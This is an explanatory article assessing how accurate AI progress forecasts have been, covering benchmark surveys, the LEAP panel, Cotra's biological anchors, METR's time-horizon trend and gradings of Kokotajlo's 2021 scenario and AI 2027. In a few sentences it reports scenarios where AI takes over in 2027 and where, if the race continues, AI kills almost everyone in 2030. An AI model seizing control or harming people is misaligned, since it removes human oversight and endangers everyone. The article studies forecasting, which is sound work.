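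People who expected HLMI by 2030 had forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The second group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance, so a year of benchmark results couldn't show which group was right about HLMI. Part of the disagreement may not be about benchmarks, since someone can expect scores to rise rapidly and still think they are weak evidence of how close HLMI is.

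AI Digest has repeated the exercise for 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the new questions again cover benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, and now also how much AI speeds up work. Nobody can score them fully until the year ends. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting and came third of the 421 in 2025, predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 50% of the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The longest such *time horizon* that METR had measured was then about five hours. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she said her forecast had been too low.

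### The LEAP panel and Todd's comparison

In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began a study called LEAP, which is planned to run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Sarma and colleagues point out that surveying the same people repeatedly makes it easier to tell real changes of mind from noise, and to see who learns best from new evidence.

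Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025, so his October 2026 comparison of different groups includes his own forecasts. He predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists expected. The best score was already about 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's respondents were much more accurate, with a median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025, even though many of them had answered months before the panel existed.

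On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, the experts' median forecast for 2026 was 14%. Todd predicted 23% and reports that AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reported 33% for problems from the third quarter of that year. The site keeps changing its problems, which may explain the difference. Both results are well above what all three groups had expected for 2026.

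Panelists also underestimated several things besides test scores, though by less. Most expected workers to use AI for 4% of their tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July. Todd's revenue forecast could turn out too high, since his median for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of the year.

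The newest published test of forecasts uses METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the best measured value was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, roughly the doubling that forecasters had expected to take eight months. Todd had predicted six hours.

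Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated the speed of progress may be biased, because he picked the examples and graded his own forecasts along with everyone else's. By his count, three of his formal forecasts were within his stated ranges and two were much too slow. He also graded forecasts for December in October, when a forecast could already have proved too low but not too high. This bias can't explain a result of 94% when the forecast was 32%, but it could affect the closer cases.

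His ranking of the groups is less well supported than the general finding. He ranks the superforecasters below the AI experts, which fits the results on the 2022 tournament's AI questions. But on METR's time horizon, the two groups gave almost the same answer, and the superforecasters' was slightly higher.

The panel has also had problems with its own questions. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal pointed out that one question was about how the panel would later judge AI progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute's report treated the answers as forecasts of the progress itself. These can differ, because a panelist may expect colleagues to judge wrongly. The institute had worded the question this way so that it could score the answers. It corrected the wording in the report and in its *Introducing LEAP*, but maintained that the main findings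 still stood.

### Why didn't skill at geopolitics carry over?

Crowd forecasts are usually fairly reliable. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. Events happened about as often as the crowds had predicted, though the forecasts were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. So the errors about AI benchmarks probably have a more specific cause.

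Having to predict far ahead can't be the main reason for the forecasters' errors, because LEAP's forecasters were also too low about a date only eight months away, and Metaculus' AI forecasts weren't worse over longer periods. It may still have contributed to errors in the 2022 tournament, whose AI questions ran for two or three years. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could judge those 60 days ahead, but the tournament's questions ran well beyond 300 days.

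A better explanation is that superforecasters became cautious by working on questions where caution makes forecasts more accurate. Most wars, resignations and treaties that people speculate about don't happen within the year, so a forecaster does well by assuming no change and revising that slowly. That habit helped them in 2022 on climate technology, where they were less wrong than the experts, but it hurt them on AI benchmarks because scores were rising several-fold within a year or two.

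The superforecasters also knew less about AI. In the tournament's first round, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Around the same time, in July 2022, Google's Minerva system raised the best score from 7% to 50%. Steinhardt thinks the experts may have looked better simply because they heard about Minerva in time. The superforecasters' later forecasts were higher but still too low.

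The superforecasters also expected slow growth in spending on the largest AI training runs. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their forecast of 6–11% a year with Epoch AI's estimate of 34–91%. At 11%, spending takes more than six years to double, and at 91% it takes about 13 months. Some participants had argued that the cost of training had been stable for years, or that companies couldn't keep increasing it. Experts in the tournament, most of whom didn't specialise in AI, expected 6–20%, which is also below Epoch AI's range.

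Percentages may also have misled people. Todd says he hadn't fully understood that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a score go from 2% to 4% and adds another two points each year will predict far too little progress if the score keeps doubling. This mistake matters most on new benchmarks, where scores start near zero, and forecasting organisers tend to choose new benchmarks.

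People can correct all of these errors, and there are signs that the superforecasters are doing so. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, they raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did, on a ten-point scale that compares technologies by their effect on society. In 2022 the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts, but in the spring 2026 survey their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'.

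## How are dates calculated from trends, and have the trends held?

Some forecasters calculate a date by extending a trend instead of asking people for one. Of the two most influential calculations, one from 2020 extends the growth in the computation used to train AI, and one from 2025 extends the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete.

### Cotra's biological anchors

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher there, in 2020 for a report on when human-level AI would arrive. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) made the question calculable by estimating when someone would be able to afford the computation needed to train transformative AI. Her median estimate was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100.

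Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). GPT-3, the most advanced language model of that year, had taken about 10²³ FLOP. Nobody knew the figure for transformative AI, so she based several guesses, called "anchors", on biology. One starts from the computing capacity of a human brain. The training required then depends on how far ahead the system has to plan, and Cotra tried periods from seconds to years. Another anchor, about 10⁴⁵ FLOP, is all the computation that animal brains have performed during evolution. She weighted the guesses by how plausible she found them.

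She then projected three trends. Researchers find better algorithms, so the same result takes less computation each year. Chips get cheaper, so a dollar buys more computation. Companies also become willing to spend more dollars on one training run. Multiplying the three growth rates gives the growth in *effective computation*. If companies buy twice as much computation and better algorithms halve the amount needed, effective computation has grown fourfold. At a constant growth rate, the wait in years is

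$$T = \frac{\ln(R/C_0)}{\ln g}$$

where $R$ is the computation required, $C_0$ is the size of today's largest training run and $g$ is the yearly growth factor. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, puts the distance from GPT-3 at about twelve factors of ten. If effective computation grows 3.6-fold a year, covering that distance takes about 22 years. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, it takes about 12. (Cotra's own median is later than the first figure because she considered a range of requirements and didn't hold growth constant.)

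Under this formula, if Cotra had set the requirement ten times too high, her date would have been less than two years late at the slower growth rate. A mistake about the growth rate would have changed the date far more.

### What happened to her inputs

In 2023 Tom Davidson updated the model to allow for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs of both versions with estimates by Epoch AI, which had data from 2020 to 2025 that the earlier forecasters lacked.

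Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and on the price of computation, which is impressive because few people in 2020 expected companies to build data centres on today's scale. They didn't account for companies running each training job for longer, but this was a smaller factor. Their main error was to underestimate algorithmic progress. They expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI estimates that it improved by 200%. In total, effective computation grew about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold they had expected.

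On these figures, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall, measured in doublings. The forecast total may be slightly off, since 3.6 is also Epoch AI's estimate for the growth of physical computation alone, but the error about algorithms is large either way.

Cotra had based that input mostly on one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that by 2019 researchers needed 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. The computation needed had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency rose by about 68% a year. Cotra suspected that progress on such a narrow, well-defined test would be faster than progress towards transformative AI, so she assumed a slower rate. Her reasoning was sensible, but the adjustment moved her estimate further from the actual rate. Later research found that efficiency improves up to ten times faster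 on hard tasks than on easy ones, because researchers have already made the simple improvements on easy ones. Even without her adjustment, the paper's figure would have been less than half the actual rate, measured in doublings.

She had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed the warning, though his main complaint was that the forecast depended on chips continuing to improve. Many other critics argued about the anchors, including the odd fact that nematode worms dominate the estimate for evolution. The choice of anchors had little effect on the date, since the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and using only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

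Cotra's uncertainty range was also too narrow. Her model gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving by the median dates forecast in early 2026. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, had said in 2022 that the model was overconfident because Cotra used single values for important growth rates instead of ranges.

When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's version, the date became 2030. Astral Codex Ten presents this as encouraging, since correcting one or two inputs would have produced a forecast that looks prescient six years later. But it looks prescient only because it matches what many forecasters now believe, which itself needs checking. Crox tested the growth rates but not the amount of computation required. We can rule out one of Cotra's cases, in which AI only needs to plan a few seconds ahead to be transformative, because AI can already do most tasks that take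 people seconds and hasn't transformed the world. The other cases remain untested.

The method also rests on a more basic assumption, which Epoch AI explains is that computation is a key bottleneck to progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, objected that a new approach to AI would make the calculation irrelevant. No such approach had appeared by early 2026, and most improvement since 2020 has come from larger and more efficient training runs. That supports Cotra's choice of what to measure, even though her median forecast now looks much too late.

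### How METR measures a time horizon

Unlike Cotra's model, METR's method measures what AI can do and extrapolates the trend, without accounting for how much computation was used. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines the *50% time horizon* as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing.

Researchers timed skilled people on about 170 tasks in software, AI research and cybersecurity, which took them from seconds to many hours. They ran 13 AI models, released between 2019 and 2025, on the same tasks. Models failed more often on tasks that took people longer. GPT-2, from 2019, completed nothing that took people more than a minute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, succeeded half the time on tasks that took people about an hour.

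For each model, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. One way to write it is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, the task length at which that chance is one half, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. METR's 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 80%.

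A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those values imply a $\beta$ of about 0.58, which makes the curve rather flat. On that curve, the model would have a 28% chance of completing a task that takes a person 24 hours.

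The horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often misread it as how long an AI can work alone. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Their chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

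### From one hour to one month

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They extended the trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. According to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), they expected AI to reach that horizon between late 2028 and early 2031.

Getting from one hour to 167 hours takes $\log_2 167$, or about 7.4, doublings. If the count starts in February 2025, the date depends entirely on how long each doubling takes.

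| Time per doubling | Period it describes | AI reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 | Spring 2029 |
| Four months | 2024, on METR's faster estimate | August 2027 |
| 89 days | 2024 to the end of 2025 | December 2026 |

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the four-month figure and describes it as a possible acceleration. The 89-day figure comes from METR's January update (2026). All three rows have the same start and target, but the dates are more than two years apart. A forecaster in early 2025 had to decide whether one fast year was a new trend or noise.

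METR assumes a constant doubling time because that fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, the type of curve that von Foerster's team fitted to population. Doubling times then got shorter, as they would on a hyperbola. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, August 2025) put them at roughly 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. But this could also be a one-time increase in pace rather than a continuing acceleration, because in 2024 companies began to release models that use more computation to reason before they answer.

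### Later measurements

The next table compares the first two trends with METR's later measurements. The trend columns start from one hour in February 2025.

| Model | Date | If doubling every 207 days | If doubling every four months | Measured 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.5 hours | 4.7 hours | 4.8 hours |
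| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | 3.6 hours | 9 hours | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 6.4 hours | 24 hours | About a working week |

Progress was faster than the original trend in every row. The last row is the least certain because its source, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), is a news summary that cites The Information. If a working week means 40 hours, the horizon doubled 5.3 times in 18 months, compared with the 2.7 doublings expected from the 207-day trend, which gives a pace multiplier of about 2.

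Faisal also gives a current doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. At that pace AI would reach 167 hours around April 2027, two years earlier than the original trend implied but a few months later than the 89-day trend did. There is therefore no sign that doubling times kept shrinking in 2026, though METR changed its tasks between the two estimates.

Some people had expected even faster progress. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that progress would be very fast in 2025, perhaps reaching an eight-hour horizon by August. The actual horizon was about three hours, and he concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than before.

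The measurements are rough. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. He quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Depending on where in that interval the true value lies, the doubling time since February 2025 could be from about two to five months. But even the bottom of the interval is above the 3.2 hours that the original trend implied, so the acceleration is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

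### When the tasks run out, or change

METR can measure a model's horizon accurately only if its tasks include some that the model can do and some that it can't. The original tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even an enlarged set as nearly saturated, and METR now warns on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The 167-hour target was therefore always well beyond what the tasks could test.

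Scores from before and after tasks are added may not be comparable. In January 2026 METR changed both its tasks and the software that runs them, and re-estimated the scores of 14 of its 33 models. Most of the new scores fell within the old margins of error. However, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models' scores on both sets of tasks and found that a doubling on the old set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new set.

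If that holds generally, some of the apparent acceleration comes from the new tasks. A trend that doubles every 89 days on the new set would double about every 107 days on the old one, so 7.4 doublings would end in April 2027 instead of December 2026. The correction is uncertain because it is based on only seven models, and the ratio between the two doubling times could be from 1.02 to 1.39. But even a ratio of 1.39 would give a doubling time of about 124 days, far below the original 207.

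METR changed the tasks again on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evidence on the skills most relevant to speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR relied on estimates of how long people would need for the longest tasks, so the newest horizons depend partly on judgement.

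The human times were already uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for people who failed a task, tasks with few attempts, and tasks that nobody finished. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

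If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. If the starting horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, that is 1.2 doublings, which moves the date by about eight months if horizons double every 207 days and by less than four months if they double every 89 days. ErnestScribbler mentions one bias he couldn't test that could affect the growth rate. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, it would have underestimated the length of those tasks in particular.

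### Objections to the tasks

A horizon in software doesn't carry over to other work, because METR found similar growth in other fields but very different levels. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A gap of 40 to 100 times is five to seven doublings, so if horizons for computer use double every four months, they are about two years behind software.

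METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. A program can check the answers, nobody else is involved, and mistakes do little harm. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that when Kwa and colleagues separated out the messier half of their longer tasks, no model succeeded on more than 30% of that messier half. He thinks this should have been the headline result, and also criticises METR for using times from a small and unrepresentative group of people. The 30% figure comes from models released in early 2025 or before, so it is out of date as a limit on what AI can do, but it is still a reason to think the horizon depends on the choice of tasks.

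The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the 50% standard in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, arguing that nobody would rely on software that fails half the time. METR answers that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short. But the trends haven't always moved together. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, but its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models.

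### Naam's evidence from real work

In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared the METR trend with data from inside AI companies in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. OpenAI and Google had published figures on how often AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed real tasks for their researchers. Naam calculated an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google figure. The horizons in *AI 2027*, whose writers expressed its path in METR-style terms, are more than 100 times longer.

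METR's explanations of the horizon account for part of this gap. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An expert who knows the project may need as little as a tenth of that time, according to Naam. METR has also found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. So METR expected horizons on real work to be shorter, but the gaps Naam reports are larger than a factor of ten.

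A constant gap would delay a forecast without refuting it. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so the delay would be about 20 months if each doubling takes four months. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is growing, based on OpenAI's 80% horizon.

But the growth rate depends heavily on the success rate chosen. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we fit METR's type of curve to only these figures, the 50% horizon grows from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grows only from about 13 to 16 minutes, which would mean doubling every 19 months.

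| Horizon at OpenAI (rough fit) | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% values are much less reliable than the 50% values because they lie well outside the two task lengths used in this fit. Naam had more detailed data and made adjustments that this fit leaves out. Still, the two rows suggest that he and METR could both be right. AI agents are quickly getting better at long tasks they used to fail but remain unreliable on short ones. The slower row matters more to a company that wants to hand over work without checking it.

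Changes in the tasks could also distort OpenAI's figures. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different work as the models improved. Success rates will rise more slowly than ability if researchers hand over harder problems as they come to trust an agent, and faster if they learn to avoid tasks that agents are bad at. Success in OpenAI's data also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so a single horizon for "AI research" averages over large differences.

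METR's latest results support part of Naam's case. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's November report on Anthropic can't settle whether Naam is right, because its estimate of faster progress relies on an index that also covers easily checked tasks, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes.

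Extending the METR trend is a reasonable way to predict AI scores on well-defined software tasks, although the original trend predicted slower progress than occurred. The method is much weaker for predicting when AI will be able to run a research project, because that depends on reliability and judgement, and the data on both cover only a few months.

### Can anyone connect computation to capability?

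A forecaster could try to combine the two methods by working out how much computation produces a given horizon and then projecting the computation. Fabricio Costa, who runs an AI consultancy, tried to make a similar forecast but found that the public data didn't allow it. His paper audits the data instead, with a cut-off of 12 August 2026.

Costa selected 62 AI systems. He found estimates of training computation for 43 of them and METR horizons for 26, but only seven had both. All 35 systems with openly released weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) had an estimate of computation, but none had a METR horizon. The other systems were closed, and their makers often keep the computation secret. Costa found no public estimate for any of the closed systems from 2026 in his sample.

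Seven systems are too few to separate the effect of computation from that of better algorithms, better data or more time spent reasoning. They are also not a random sample, because companies choose what to disclose and disclose less about their newest models. This also makes Cotra's inputs harder to check. Outsiders can still follow spending and chip prices, but they increasingly have to guess how much computation went into training the leading models.

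Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record, or 73%, came from METR's time-horizon programme. He warns that a flaw in METR's tasks would affect all 52, so they aren't independent confirmations. The percentage partly reflects his selection, because he built the record to study METR's horizons and says it isn't a census. But the worry applies beyond his sample, because many forecasters rely on METR's time-horizon chart.

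He doesn't conclude that forecasting AI is impossible, but suggests that whoever revises a benchmark should run a planned group of systems on both the old and new versions. He estimates that detecting a 10% difference in scale between METR's first two sets of tasks would require measuring about 31 systems on both. METR had enough old models, but some are no longer publicly available, and others, such as GPT-3, would need substantial changes to the software before they could attempt the new tasks.

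## How much of the AI 2027 scenario and its 2021 predecessor has come true?

A scenario forecast describes a whole course of events, including business, politics and public opinion, whereas METR extends one measured trend. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, published an earlier scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. We can now compare all five years of that scenario, and about the first twenty months of *AI 2027*, with what happened.

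### How a scenario becomes a forecast

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had come true, and continued this way up to 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) suggests later checking whether events are roughly following such a story and estimating how fast they are moving compared with it. If they are moving at half speed, the remaining events should take twice as long as in the story.

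A detailed scenario is unlikely to come true in full. If it has 20 independent details and each is 90% likely, all 20 will happen only 12% of the time. But a writer who picks the likeliest event at every step will produce a story too uneventful to be realistic, as Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Filan (2026) in episode *50* of the podcast AXRP. Something with a 3% chance each month probably won't happen in any given month, but it has a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably had too few of these unlikely events.

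### The 2021 scenario, claim by claim

The most systematic outside grading is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), which covers 35 claims about the first three years.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Just over half of the claims were fully right, but the share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. Every claim the grader marked wrong went beyond what most experts believed in 2021. Giving two points for a fully right claim and one for a partly right claim produces an average of 1.34. Isaac Asimov's predictions averaged 0.82 on the same scale, though they looked 36 years ahead on average.

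The grading took about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and covered claims as vague as "the hype is building". The grader changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo.

Two other reviews cover individual claims and the later years. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the scenario with Kokotajlo in early 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some misses, but its writer, Scott Alexander, isn't a neutral judge because he rewrote the drafts of *AI 2027*.

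| Year in the scenario | Claim | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Revenue repays the cost of training within about a year | OpenAI's yearly revenue rate passed $2 billion | Right |
| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Grok-2 used about 3 × 10²⁵ | Right |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | The US restricted exports in late 2022 | Right, or two years late |
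| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | The shortage got worse and most factories ran late | Wrong |
| 2024 | Hype fades and chatbots gain users more slowly | Both kept growing | Wrong |
| 2024–26 | AI propaganda transforms politics and splits the internet | Little sign of either | Wrong |
| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts | An AI called Cicero did so in late 2022, with a caveat | Three years late |
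| 2025 | Developers make models run longer before answering, instead of making them bigger | Reasoning models and agents became the focus | Right |
| 2025 | AI mostly writes a popular post on the forum LessWrong | Neither Collier nor Kokotajlo knows of one | Probably wrong |
| 2026 | AI assistants become useful for serious work | They did | Right |
| 2026 | Assistants play video games with their users | This costs too much and would earn little | Wrong |
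| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people regularly use chatbots | Kokotajlo says billions do | Too low |

Some of these grades depend on how we read the claim. Kokotajlo wrote that in 2024 the two countries were "in a full-on chip battle now, with export controls and tariffs". Collier and Alexander both treat this as two years late. But the sentence describes the situation in 2024 and doesn't say the controls began then, so it seems fairer to count it as right. Graders also disagree about his claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* ranks it among his three most impressive predictions, while Collier points out that companies trained some bigger ones.

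In the 2021 scenario, Kokotajlo expected companies to train language models on the game Diplomacy and then turn them into assistants. Companies instead trained the models on problems in mathematics, coding and web research. He was roughly right about when useful agents would arrive but wrong about how companies would build them. Cicero's early success at Diplomacy was also partial, since Kokotajlo recalls that it matched people only when its opponents didn't know they were playing against an AI.

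Kokotajlo's predictions about propaganda were his biggest miss, because propaganda takes up much of the story from 2024 onwards. He predicted that by 2026 the internet would have split into territories with separate censorship, including a Christian one with its own email, social network and payment system. He told Collier that he was probably wrong, but added that outsiders would struggle to detect subtle AI persuasion. That may be so, but they would surely have noticed if the internet had split in this way.

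Collier wondered whether people who expect fast AI progress underestimate how long physical things take. Kokotajlo disagreed, saying that chip factories were only one case and that he had correctly expected no self-driving cars and no AI-driven jump in world economic growth. One case isn't enough to settle the question, though Kurzweil's predictions were also less accurate about physical things than about software.

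The scenario's good record may also be partly due to selection, since people are more likely to remember a scenario that did well. Kokotajlo challenged his critics to produce an equally detailed and more accurate story from 2021. A fairer test would compare scenarios chosen before the outcome was known.

Daniel Kokotajlo never published the chapter of "What 2026 Looks Like" that would matter most for 2030. He later wrote that his median date for AGI was about 2029 when he wrote the story. In his unfinished draft, AI takes over in 2027, and he expected a singularity between 2027 and 2029. He also thought that many readers who expected AGI to be more than 20 years away had found the published part plausible. If so, the accuracy of that part is only weak evidence for his view over theirs.

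### How fast is reality moving compared with AI 2027?

*AI 2027* starts in mid-2025 with unreliable AI agents that slowly improve at programming. AI makes research on AI software 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 and 1.9 times as fast by the end of that year. In early 2027 it takes over all coding, and within about a year it becomes *superintelligent*, meaning much better than the best people at every cognitive task. *AI 2027* calls this rapid improvement a *takeoff*. The scenario has two endings. In one, the AI race continues and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down and keeps its AI under control.

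In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025 with a pace multiplier (actual progress divided by predicted progress). On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software, the best score was 72% at the start. AI 2027 predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5%. The score rose 2.5 percentage points instead of the predicted 13, so the multiplier is 0.19.

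| Measure | *AI 2027* | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| AI's speed-up of software research | Rises during 2025 | Reached by December roughly the level assumed for April |
| Computing power | Several predictions | Mostly on pace, though the largest training run may not have grown |

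Flaws in the benchmark may partly explain the first result. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, so a model would have had to pass some of those tests to score 85%.

Averaging the results by category gave a pace of between 58% and 66%, and the project settled on roughly 65%. Averaging the individual predictions gave a higher mean of 75%, with a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. The writers sensibly preferred the category average, which gave them a lower score, because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it.

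It also makes a large difference to the dates. The table stretches the story's 2027 takeoff by each multiplier, counting from April 2025.

| Pace multiplier | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends in superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (as written) | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 0.84 | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.58 | April 2028 | December 2029 |

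Choosing a different way to average the same 15 results can therefore shift the projected date of superintelligence by almost a year and a half. The project also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. Adjusting for that moved its forecast for the takeoff from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### The wrong graph and the missing speed-up

AI 2027's grade on METR's time horizon at 80% success depends on which prediction we use. The graph that AI 2027 published in April 2025 contained an error. AI progressed at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, and at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a corrected curve from the same model. The corrected curve is the better test of the forecasters' reasoning, but a strict grader would use the published one because it is what readers saw.

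The blog Second Thoughts argued that the speed-up of AI research is the most important part of the forecast, that it had reached only 17% of the predicted level, and that the overall figure of 65% was therefore misleading. Kokotajlo replied that the 17% was so low because his team had changed its view of where AI stood in April 2025, after seeing a METR experiment in which programmers took longer when they could use AI tools.

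As a hypothetical example, suppose the writers thought that AI was speeding up research 1.3-fold in April and would reach 1.6-fold by December, but now think the speedup rose from 1.1-fold to 1.35-fold. The increase is 0.05 from their original starting point, or 17% of the predicted 0.3, and 0.25 from the revised one, or 83%.

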